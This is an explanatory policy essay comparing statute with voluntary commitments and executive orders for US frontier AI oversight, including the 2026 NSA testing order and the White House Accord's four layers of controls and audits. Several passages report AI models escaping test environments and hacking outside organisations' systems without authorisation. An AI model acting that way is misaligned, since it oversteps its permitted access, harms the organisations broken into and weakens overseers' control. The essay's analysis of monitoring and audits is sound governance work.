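# Whether voluntary commitments and executive guidance can substitute for statute in frontier AI oversight

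## Frontier AI oversight and the instruments it can rest on

Frontier AI oversight is what governments do to learn how capable the strongest AI models are and to influence how companies build, test and release them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change. In July 2023 the term meant anything more powerful than GPT-4 or Claude 2, which newer models have long since surpassed. A government can base its oversight on statute, which is law passed by a legislature. It can also rely on company promises, presidential orders, agency documents and expert bodies, as the US federal government has mostly done for frontier models. Whether these can substitute for statute became a pressing question in September 2026, when President Trump and six companies signed a safety accord that creates no legal duties.

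Rules for frontier models have to specify which models they cover. Many rule-makers have used a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. The European Union's AI Act puts extra requirements on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules, used 10²⁶. A fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be above the European threshold by the end of 2028. Compute is also a less reliable indicator of capability than it used to be. Epoch AI, a research group, has pointed out that more operations reliably meant a stronger model when initial training used 90 to 99% of a model's compute. Developers now also improve models by other methods, such as training one model on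 the outputs of another, which regulators' compute counts often leave out.

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 (the June 2026 order) relies on tested capability instead. The director of the National Security Agency designates a model as a "covered frontier model" based on classified tests of its cyber abilities. A model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would presumably not qualify.

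Officials want to examine a model before release because of what it might let people do. The Biden administration's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists dangers companies should test for, including help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, help with finding and exploiting software flaws, and a model's capacity to copy itself. Testing before release matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can then download and modify the model and nobody can recall it.

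Testing before release will still miss things. The Trump administration conceded in its July 2025 AI Action Plan (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. Governments therefore also want to hear about faults and accidents after release. Some accidents happen before release. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. A government that looked only at finished products would learn of such cases late, if at all.

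### Five instruments

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone within its terms, willing or not | The penalties, lawsuits or orders for which it provides | Repeal, expiry, a court ruling or, for a state law, pre-emption (displacement by federal law) |
| Executive order | A president | Federal agencies and their staff | The president can discipline or dismiss officials | The same president or a later one revokes it |
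| Guidance | A federal agency or White House office | Nobody | Nothing | Its issuer revises or withdraws it |
| Voluntary commitment | A company, often at a government's invitation | The company, as a matter of honour | Bad publicity and lost goodwill | The company drops it, or its stated term runs out |
| Advisory body | A president, an agency or a legislature | Nobody | Nothing: others may ignore its advice | Its mandate expires, or whoever created it dissolves it |

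California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, is the first American statute on frontier AI safety. Its provisions apply whether or not a company consents to them. Large frontier developers must write, implement and publish a framework for managing the risks of their models, according to the bill summary on CalMatters. The law also provides for reports of critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for noncompliance, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explained.

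An executive order has a narrower reach. No statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders, but the power is widely accepted. An order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from the research service of the US Congress. It cannot by itself create new duties for private companies. Presidents usually add that nobody can enforce the order in court, as Trump did in the June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave agencies 60 days to design a testing framework with developers. If they had missed the deadline, no outsider could have sued under the order.

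Guidance can matter without binding anyone. The best-known American example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a set of methods for finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) described the framework as voluntary, and a year later the White House reported that organisations in the United States and abroad had widely adopted it. The framework is easy to rewrite, however. In the Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to delete the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It also told the budget office to look for other guidance that hinders AI and to have agencies revise or repeal it. The broader term "executive guidance" covers these agency documents and the non-binding requests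 to companies in presidential orders and frameworks.

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise about how it will build, test or release models, with no legal penalty written into it. Some companies make these promises jointly at a government's request, while others publish their own policies, known as safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer uses its framework to name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as enabling people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. The framework also sets out when the developer will test for these capabilities and how the results affect its decisions about release. The company chooses the capabilities, runs the tests and can rewrite the policy.

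Advisory bodies study, test or recommend, but cannot order a company to act. How permanent they are depends on who set them up. Congress wrote the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee into the US Code, according to the definitions in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI), has no such statutory basis. It had 120 days to report on risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), and adopted its charter in mid-October 2026, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). Some advisory bodies do technical work, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has tested models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft chose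 to submit, according to the law firm Taft's briefing *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

### Seven tasks of oversight

These instruments differ so much in form that it is more useful to ask what tasks any arrangement for overseeing frontier AI has to perform than to compare them directly. There are roughly seven such tasks.

1. Someone has to set a standard that a company can meet or miss. The six companies in the September 2026 accord have agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.
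2. The standard has to cover all relevant developers, including any that would rather stay out. SB 53 applies to whoever has trained a high-compute frontier model or begun to train one, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, while the accord applies to its signatories.
3. The overseer needs information. Under the June 2026 order, developers can offer the government pre-release access, meaning a chance to test a model before it goes to the public. Information that reaches officials may go no further: in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates had to ask Trump to publish the framework that governs this access.
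4. Somebody other than the company has to verify what it reports. The accord's signatories have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor.
5. There has to be a way to stop or change a release. A licensing office that could refuse a model until its developer fixed a fault would have that power, and Trump stated in the June 2026 order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing.
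6. Those who break the rules should face a penalty, and those they harm should get compensation. California's attorney general can seek the penalty. A hospital that lost its records to a runaway AI agent would still need some way to recover its losses.
7. The arrangement has to outlast a change of leaders. President Biden's executive order on AI did not: it lasted less than fifteen months, until Trump returned to office.

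Voluntary commitments and executive guidance substitute for a statute if they perform these tasks. A commitment that exists alongside a law, or fills the time until one passes, may be well worth having without being a substitute. Statutes can also fail at these tasks, since legislators may set a compute threshold that becomes outdated or provide for fines but nothing for victims. Commitments and guidance should therefore be compared with the laws that legislatures actually pass.

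### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 accord

The American record is short, and presidents of both parties have used commitments and orders.

- July 2023: on the 21st the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments, as WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) records.
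- September 2023: eight more companies (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability) joined in a second round, which the White House called a "bridge to government action".
- October 2023: on the 30th Biden signed the order White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), under which agencies wrote safety guidance and built up their capacity to test models.
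- May 2024: at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries, China among them, promised to publish safety frameworks for their frontier models.
- January 2025: Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day back in office.
- July 2025: the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which set out to remove rules that slow AI development while funding research on how to evaluate models.
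- December 2025: Trump signed an order against state AI laws that set up a litigation task force in the Justice Department.
- June 2026: on the 2nd Trump signed the order that invites developers to submit their most capable models for government testing before release.
- September 2026: on the 29th Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a promise of internal controls, outside audits and board oversight.

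The idea that voluntary commitments might replace a statute arose after the first commitments were made. In 2023 the White House presented them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said that managing the risks of AI would require new laws and enforcement. Three years later the signatories of the Accord said only that codifying its measures might eventually make sense. Trump called the document "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) found that the people around the Accord already disagreed about its purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

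### What the companies promised in 2023

The eight commitments of July 2023 remain the most detailed set of promises that American AI companies have made jointly to a president. In plain words, each company undertook to:

1. test its models for dangerous abilities before major public releases, using both its own staff and independent experts who try to make the model misbehave (the trade calls this red-teaming);
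2. work towards sharing information with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, through a common forum;
3. guard the weights of unreleased models against theft, by limiting access to staff whose jobs require it and watching for insider threats;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes;
5. develop watermarks or other markers that let people recognise AI-generated sound and images, with tools to check whether its own system made a given item;
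6. publish a report with each significant new model, covering its safety tests, its limitations, its effects on society and the uses for which it is and is not suitable;
7. prioritise research on harms to society, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats.

The commitments are narrower than the list suggests. Where one mentions particular models, it applies only to those more powerful overall than any on the market in July 2023. Read literally, the commitments would have let a company release a model just as strong as GPT-4 without testing it or reporting on it. The companies also said they meant the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

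The wording of the commitments makes compliance easier to judge for some than for others. Anyone can check whether a company has published a report or opened a bounty programme. It is much harder for outsiders to see who has access to the weights inside a company, and a promise to "prioritize" research is difficult to break. Companies agreed to let independent experts test their models by attacking them, but not to let anyone audit whether they had complied with the commitments. None of them promised to hold back a model that did badly in its tests.

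## The voluntary arrangement in force in the United States

As of December 2026, the federal arrangement for frontier models rests on three documents, all of which a company can ignore without breaking any law. The June 2026 order and a framework that the White House agreed with developers in August allow a company to show the government a model before release. The Accord covers how companies control their own models. To see how taking part works for a developer, suppose a company is a few months from releasing a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

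### Designation by the National Security Agency

The developer first needs to know whether its model is a covered frontier model, which it cannot determine alone. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to build a classified benchmarking process to test how well a model can hack, and to choose the threshold at which a model counts as covered. The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models, has only a consultative role.

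It is reasonable to keep such tests secret, because developers could train a model to do badly on public tests, and attackers could learn from them which skills worry the government most. But secrecy leaves developers guessing where the threshold is. The order reduces this uncertainty a little by letting officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate" and letting developers ask about a model still in development. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, advised companies to start measuring their models' cyber skills themselves and to consider which employees would need security clearances.

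The process also depends on developers' cooperation. The NSA can test any model already on sale, but it can test an unreleased one only if the developer provides it.

### Pre-release access and trusted partners

If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer much less time and still comply. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Officials must protect the developer's trade secrets and guard the model against theft, including by insiders.

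The order counts the 30 days back from release to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations that get the model before everyone else. News reports have tended to count them back from general release instead. The government therefore gets the model first, then the partners, then the public. The order sets no time limit on the partners' stage, and the developer decides when it ends.

Partners get early access because a model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. If banks and software makers have it first, they can fix the flaws it finds before criminals get the same tool. Anthropic had already restricted its Mythos model to a small group that included large technology companies and banks, and on the day Trump signed the order it announced that it had added another 150 organisations, Fortune (2026) reported. The order's main addition is that the developer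 and the government choose the partners together.

Most of the order's other provisions are also about defending computer systems. Trump told CISA to give state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, easier access to cyber defence tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. He gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, which companies may choose to join, where companies and agencies work together to find and confirm software flaws and distribute patches. The order is a plan for cyber defence that gives the government an early look at some models, and it does not create a general system of AI oversight.

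The order sets no standard that a model must pass in testing. A designation means that a model is very capable, not that its safeguards are too weak. If the test results alarmed NSA staff, they could tell the developer and ask it to wait, and the developer might well agree. But the order gives them no power to extend the 30 days, demand a fix or keep the model off the market.

Trump wrote in the order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. The clause limits only the powers officials can claim under that section, and it would not stop Congress from creating a licensing requirement by statute.

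### What a developer risks by staying out

A developer that never contacts the NSA faces no penalty. Levi and colleagues nevertheless expected some disadvantages. Such a company might find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become a trusted partner for other companies' models. These are the lawyers' predictions of how officials would treat a company that had turned them down, not terms of the order. They seem reasonable, though they matter much less to a developer that sells nothing to the government.

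The largest developers showed little reluctance to take part. Google and Microsoft had agreed in May to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner. When the order came out, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it as an important step, Fortune reported. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, added that safety frameworks should continue to be developed "through democratic institutions", which is compatible with a statute.

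The order does have one section backed by penalties. Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who send AI agents to do it. The offences he listed, such as computer fraud and wire fraud, can carry prison terms under statutes that Congress passed long before the order. A developer commits none of these offences by releasing a frontier model without first showing it to anyone, even if a hacker later uses that model to commit them.

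### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The order left the practical details to officials, who had until 1 August to produce a framework. On 4 August the White House presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Public knowledge of the framework comes from press reports and people familiar with the discussions, so some details may be wrong.

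By these accounts, the framework covers a model if it is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents a national security risk. A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not release, so customers can use it only through the developer's own service or a partner's. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". These criteria do not fully match the June order, which uses capability in cyber operations as its criterion and makes no exception for models with open weights. The framework excludes those models, but its "national-security risk" criterion could also cover biological and chemical weapons.

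The exclusion of open-weight models is the most consequential detail in the reports. A developer can withdraw or repair a closed model after release because the model stays on computers that the developer or its partners control. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, so the framework apparently omits the models for which early testing matters most. These include the open-weight models of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developers that most worry policymakers in Washington. The framework may have had no way to include them, since a Chinese company would be unlikely to volunteer its model to the NSA, but American developers of open-weight models might have taken part.

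Some of those developers are unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. Nolan found disagreement about whether the exclusion helps or harms them. It spares them a review, which could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, but customers may come to prefer closed models they regard as "government-approved". Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and smaller developers fear that the largest ones are shaping the rules to suit themselves.

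Officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible rather than early versions. This timing suits a review of what the public is about to get, since a model's abilities can change a good deal in the last stages of training. It is less suited to learning about dangers during development, because developers test unreleased models for weeks or months and use them for their own work. Several of the 2026 accidents happened in that period, most of which is over by the time a launch-ready model reaches the government.

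The framework may restrict the developer's own use of the model during the review. The submitted model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and Axios, as quoted by Nolan, reported that employees "would be limited from accessing models". If that reading is right, the framework affects internal deployment, the use of an unreleased model inside the company that made it, which many earlier proposals for governing AI had overlooked. A company whose engineers rely on its newest model would also have to do without it, or use it much less, for up to a month. Since the developer decides whether to submit the model and for how long, a strict rule could lead to shorter reviews or to none.

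The public has not seen the framework's thresholds or its list of trusted partners. Several officials share the review, with no single agency in charge, and it is unclear who would speak for the government if they disagreed about a model. The reports also do not explain what happens after an alarming result. Some critics think the framework amounts to hidden licensing, while others object that a voluntary rulebook that only companies can read protects nobody. When a developer announces that it has followed the framework, the secrecy also prevents outsiders from comparing what it did with what the framework asks for.

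### The four layers of the Accord

The developer meets the Accord in a different way, through its own chief executive and board. The signed document has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). It is two pages long, one of them filled with signatures, and Trump published it on his social media platform. The signatories describe four layers of controls and audits:

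1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The dangers include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The company also has to ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team. The company gives a group of its own staff the authority to check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
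3. An external auditor or evaluator. An independent outsider assesses whether the controls, the monitoring and the detection of problems are operating as intended.
4. A committee of the board. Independent directors receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company deals with what they find.

This goes further than the June order because it covers biological and chemical dangers as well as cyber ones, and it applies while a model is still in training. A company that kept to it would be monitoring its models in the months before any version was ready to launch. Mascellino pointed out that the line about unintended access followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached beyond their test environments.

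The Accord's third layer also adds an outside audit of the company's conduct, which the 2023 commitments lacked. How much this audit achieves depends on the phrase "operating as intended". Suppose a company's safeguard against escapes is an alarm that alerts staff whenever a model in testing connects to an outside computer. An auditor can check that the alarm goes off and that somebody responds. But on the reported wording, the company itself judges the design of the safeguard, including whether an alarm is enough or the test environment should have had no internet connection in the first place. An auditor could therefore give a clean report on a weak safeguard that worked as planned.

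The wording "auditor or evaluator" matters for similar reasons. A company can satisfy the third layer with either, and it picks the firm. An auditor in the usual sense examines procedures and records, while an evaluator would more likely test the models.

The results then go to the board committee. None of the four layers includes a report to a government agency, and none includes the 2023 promise to publish a report with each significant new model. The signatories wrote that the layers would give the public confidence that the technology was operating as intended. For now, unless a company chose to publish the findings, that confidence would have to rest on knowing that an audit had taken place.

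### "Should" and "committed"

According to Mascellino, the Accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models "should" establish the four layers, which is advice to the whole industry. The closing passage, quoted by Webindia123, is firmer, saying that the signatories believe the controls and audits are critical whether or not anyone requires them, and that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The most natural reading is that the six companies recommend the four layers to everyone and promise to establish their own. Press accounts that say the Accord "mandates" or "requires" things overstate its force.

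"Over time," the signatories wrote in the same passage, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." They did not commit to supporting such a law or set a date for considering one. Still, the line has some value for those who want a statute, because six large companies have signed a list of measures and conceded that a legislature might reasonably make them compulsory. Any of them would find it awkward to argue later that independent audits are unworkable.

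Trump signed as president, but his signature adds no enforcement. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that nobody had announced any mechanism for upholding the commitments. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and doubted that outsiders could do much better: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." He mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA for cases in which someone misuses a model, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies for deceiving consumers and is therefore the most obvious federal body to pursue a company that broke a public promise. He also told reporters that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls*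 (2026).

### Who signed and who did not

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. These companies include the makers of the strongest American models. Nvidia differs from the rest because it mainly makes the chips that other companies use to train their models.

The most notable absences are Amazon and Microsoft. Both made the 2023 commitments, and Microsoft was one of the companies that reviewed the August framework at the White House. No reason for their absence is public, and it may mean little. Microsoft could follow all four layers without having signed, and both companies could sign later. No Chinese developer has signed either, nor have any of the smaller American companies that might have a frontier model in a year or two. A company that joins the frontier after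 September 2026 comes under the Accord only if it asks to.

### The dates set in December

The White House announced the Accord's first deadlines on 3 December 2026, saying that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire their external auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Reuters attributed the timetable to the Super Intelligence Force.

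The two December items are firm commitments, since on 1 January each company will either have a team and an auditor or not. They are also easy to keep, because a company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, before the auditor has examined anything. The January item is closer to an aim, as either detailed requirements or a few general sentences would count as minimum standards. It is also a little odd that the auditors will be in place a month before they have a common standard to apply. If the standards are demanding, they could remedy the main weakness of the third layer by giving auditors something to measure against other than the company's own intentions.

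The signatories' other plans are looser. They agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve, which leaves the companies to write future standards themselves.

### Who performs the seven tasks

The table compares the three documents across the seven tasks of oversight. The last column lists what none of them assigns to anyone, based on their publicly known contents.

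| Task | June 2026 order and August framework | The Accord | Left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a standard | The NSA director decides which models are covered; there is no pass mark for safety | The companies, with minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 | A safety standard written by anyone independent of the companies |
| Cover all relevant developers | Those that volunteer, and apparently only with closed models | The six signatories | Developers that prefer to stay out |
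| Obtain information | Officials, for up to 30 days, if the developer offers access | Each company's board committee | A duty to inform the government or the public, including about accidents |
| Verify it | Officials test the model's cyber skills | An external auditor or evaluator that the company hires | An outside judgement on whether the safeguards are strong enough |
| Stop or change a release | Nobody | The company itself, through its board | Any power outside the company |
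| Penalise and compensate | Prosecutors, against people who use AI to hack, under older statutes | Nobody | A penalty for breaking a commitment, and compensation for victims |
| Outlast a change of leaders | Nobody: a president can revoke the order | Nobody: a company can drop its promise | Any guarantee that the arrangement will continue |

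## The case for relying on commitments and executive guidance

Defenders of this arrangement generally want companies to do most of the oversight themselves. They made their case most fully in September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on the 12th calling on the industry to slow down. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, put responsibility for safety on developers and thought fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News's *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. In October Jay Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence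 Force, promised to prevent overregulation that stifles innovation, according to Deccan Chronicle.

Five arguments support this position, apart from the claim that restrictions would cause the United States to lose its lead over China. All five are easiest to make against a rigid statute, one that fixes a number or test method in law. But Congress could instead pass a flexible statute that creates a few lasting duties and lets an agency choose the thresholds and tests, so a case for having no statute has to hold against that kind too.

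### Speed

1. Frontier models change a great deal within months.
2. Companies and presidents can make or revise a commitment in weeks.
3. Congress takes years to pass a law and may take years more to amend it.
4. Oversight that has to keep up with the models should therefore rest on commitments and guidance.

Commitments can be made quickly. Trump and the six companies signed the Accord 17 days after Amodei's essay. In Congress, by contrast, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, but Roll Call found none with enough support to pass (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, saw no proposal close to a vote.

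This comparison slightly overstates the Accord's speed, since its minimum standards are not due until four months after the signing, but that is still fast compared with Congress.

People who cite the delay in Congress as a reason not to legislate cause some of that delay. Trump opposes restrictions on AI companies, and Johnson largely controls which bills reach the House floor. Even with their support, disagreement would remain, because Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, objects to a light-touch law and to replacing state laws with a weak federal standard. But a legislature can move faster. California's SB 53 went from introduction to signature in less than nine months in 2025, although Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill the year before.

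With a flexible statute, Congress would need to act only once. The agency would still be slower than a company, since American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it, which often takes a year or more. Speed is therefore a good reason to keep test methods out of the text of a law and to use commitments while Congress argues, but not to leave out duties that stay the same from one model to the next. For example, a developer whose AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers should tell the hospital, whichever model the agent runs on. The flexibility that lets a company strengthen its promise in a week also lets it weaken that promise just as quickly.

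### Expertise

Johnson told CNN on 13 September that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people at the frontier, according to Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*. Written out, the argument is:

1. Good rules for frontier models require detailed knowledge of how the models work and fail.
2. Developers have this knowledge, and legislators and agencies mostly lack it.
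3. Developers should therefore write the rules and apply them.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar point two days later, calling safety a problem for engineers and not for lawyers, according to *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Even some people who want stricter rules accept the premise about knowledge. The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma, who proposes licences for AI engineers, thinks that government "lacks the agility and expertise" to solve AI's problems alone (*AI's Hippocratic Oath*, 2025). The premise is less convincing for hacking, where Trump himself assigned the NSA to test models and decide which ones to cover.

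A company that knows about a danger may still not act on it. As Basu noted, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. By that account, OpenAI had the expertise it needed, but the people with that expertise did not make the decision.

Johnson himself raised another difficulty when he complained that the companies "all have very different ideas on what the guardrails should be". If the experts disagree, deferring to them does not produce a common rule, so either somebody chooses between their proposals or each company follows its own.

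A legislature can use developers' knowledge without leaving the final decision to them. Under Sharma's proposal, engineers would need licences to build commercial AI products, while the profession would write the technical and ethical standards and police its members. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, wants the industry to work out how to regulate itself first. Congress could then codify some of the results so that violations have consequences. Developers' expertise is a reason to let them draft technical rules, but it has little bearing on whether the law should make them follow those rules.

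### Premature rules

1. Nobody yet knows the best way to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.
2. A statute written now would have to fix some test for doing so.
3. Congress would be slow to replace that test when a better one appeared.
4. In the meantime the old test would miss dangerous models and burden safe ones.
5. Governments should therefore use documents they can easily rewrite until the science is more settled.

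This is probably the strongest of the five arguments. Johnson offered evidence for it on the day of the Accord, in remarks that his office published as *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026). A Senate working group produced a 31-page statement of principles in May 2024, and a House task force that Johnson had helped set up that February published principles and ideas for legislation in December. Johnson said much of this work had since been "rendered obsolete because the frontier labs are so far in front". If Congress had turned it into detailed law in early 2025, some of that law might well have been out of date by the autumn of 2026.

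But Johnson did not name any proposal that had become obsolete, and both documents were non-binding texts rather than laws. Such texts are supposed to be easy to revise, but that is only useful if someone revises them, and these two went out of date anyway. Some of the 2023 commitments had a similar problem because they used the best models of July 2023 as their reference point.

### A threshold fixed in training compute

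The argument is more convincing when the rule sets a numerical threshold. Suppose a statute covers every model that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Compute is attractive because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and counting operations is easier than measuring danger. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations when the law passes will need only 10²⁶/*g*ᵗ after *t* years.

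The rate is uncertain, but a several-fold gain each year is realistic. The table shows how much compute the same capability would need at a lower and a higher rate.

| Years after the law passes | Operations needed if efficiency triples each year | Operations needed if it rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

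Suppose legislators set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because models trained with that much compute had begun to give real help with biological weapons. A year later, a developer could build a model that gave the same help with a sixth to a third of the compute, and the law would not cover it.

A fixed threshold can also miss models at the frontier. A developer might always use 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. If efficiency tripled each year, then after two years its newest model would be as capable as one that would have needed 8.1 × 10²⁶ operations when the law passed, about eight times the threshold.

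Lowering the number every year would only partly solve this. To keep up with sixfold gains, the legislature would have to cut the threshold to 2.8 × 10²⁴ within two years. The law would then also cover much weaker models trained with that much compute using older methods. The calculation also treats efficiency as a single figure, when a new training method might improve a model's coding a great deal and its chemistry hardly at all, so legislators could not know in advance how quickly their threshold would stop covering models with the dangerous capabilities they cared about.

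The EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem by letting the European Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold without new legislation and designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable. Congress could copy this, or drop compute and have an agency designate models by tested capability, as the NSA's director does under the June 2026 order. The compute example therefore counts strongly against writing a fixed number into a statute, but only weakly against a statute that lets an agency choose the measure.

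Delegation helps less if legislators misjudge which activity is dangerous. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the cyberattacks of that summer, on targets including the AI platform Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States, came from models that companies had not yet released. An agency with power only over releases could not have reached those experiments by updating its thresholds, so Congress would have had to pass another law. The June order has much the same gap, but the Accord's signatories included monitoring during training only a few months after the attacks. This speed gives commitments an advantage over even a fairly flexible statute, unless Congress gives the agency power over development from the start.

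### Compliance cost

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that restricting AI's development would "unfairly benefit incumbents", according to Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025). He also thought it would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. The argument about incumbents has these steps:

1. Complying with a law has large fixed costs, such as lawyers, audits and paperwork.
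2. A large company can spread these costs over much more revenue than a small one.
3. Heavy rules therefore protect the largest companies from competition.
4. A government that wants competition should avoid such rules.

Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 25% for one that earns $20 million.

Legislators can reduce this problem by putting the heaviest duties on the largest developers, as California did in SB 53. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, take the same approach in their federal bill, which would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model would have no such duty. The type of duty also matters, since publishing a framework is a much lighter burden than waiting months for a licence.

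As training becomes more efficient, however, an exempt small company may be able to afford to train a dangerous model. An agency with flexible powers would face the same choice as Congress between sparing small developers and covering every dangerous model, so this part of the argument still holds.

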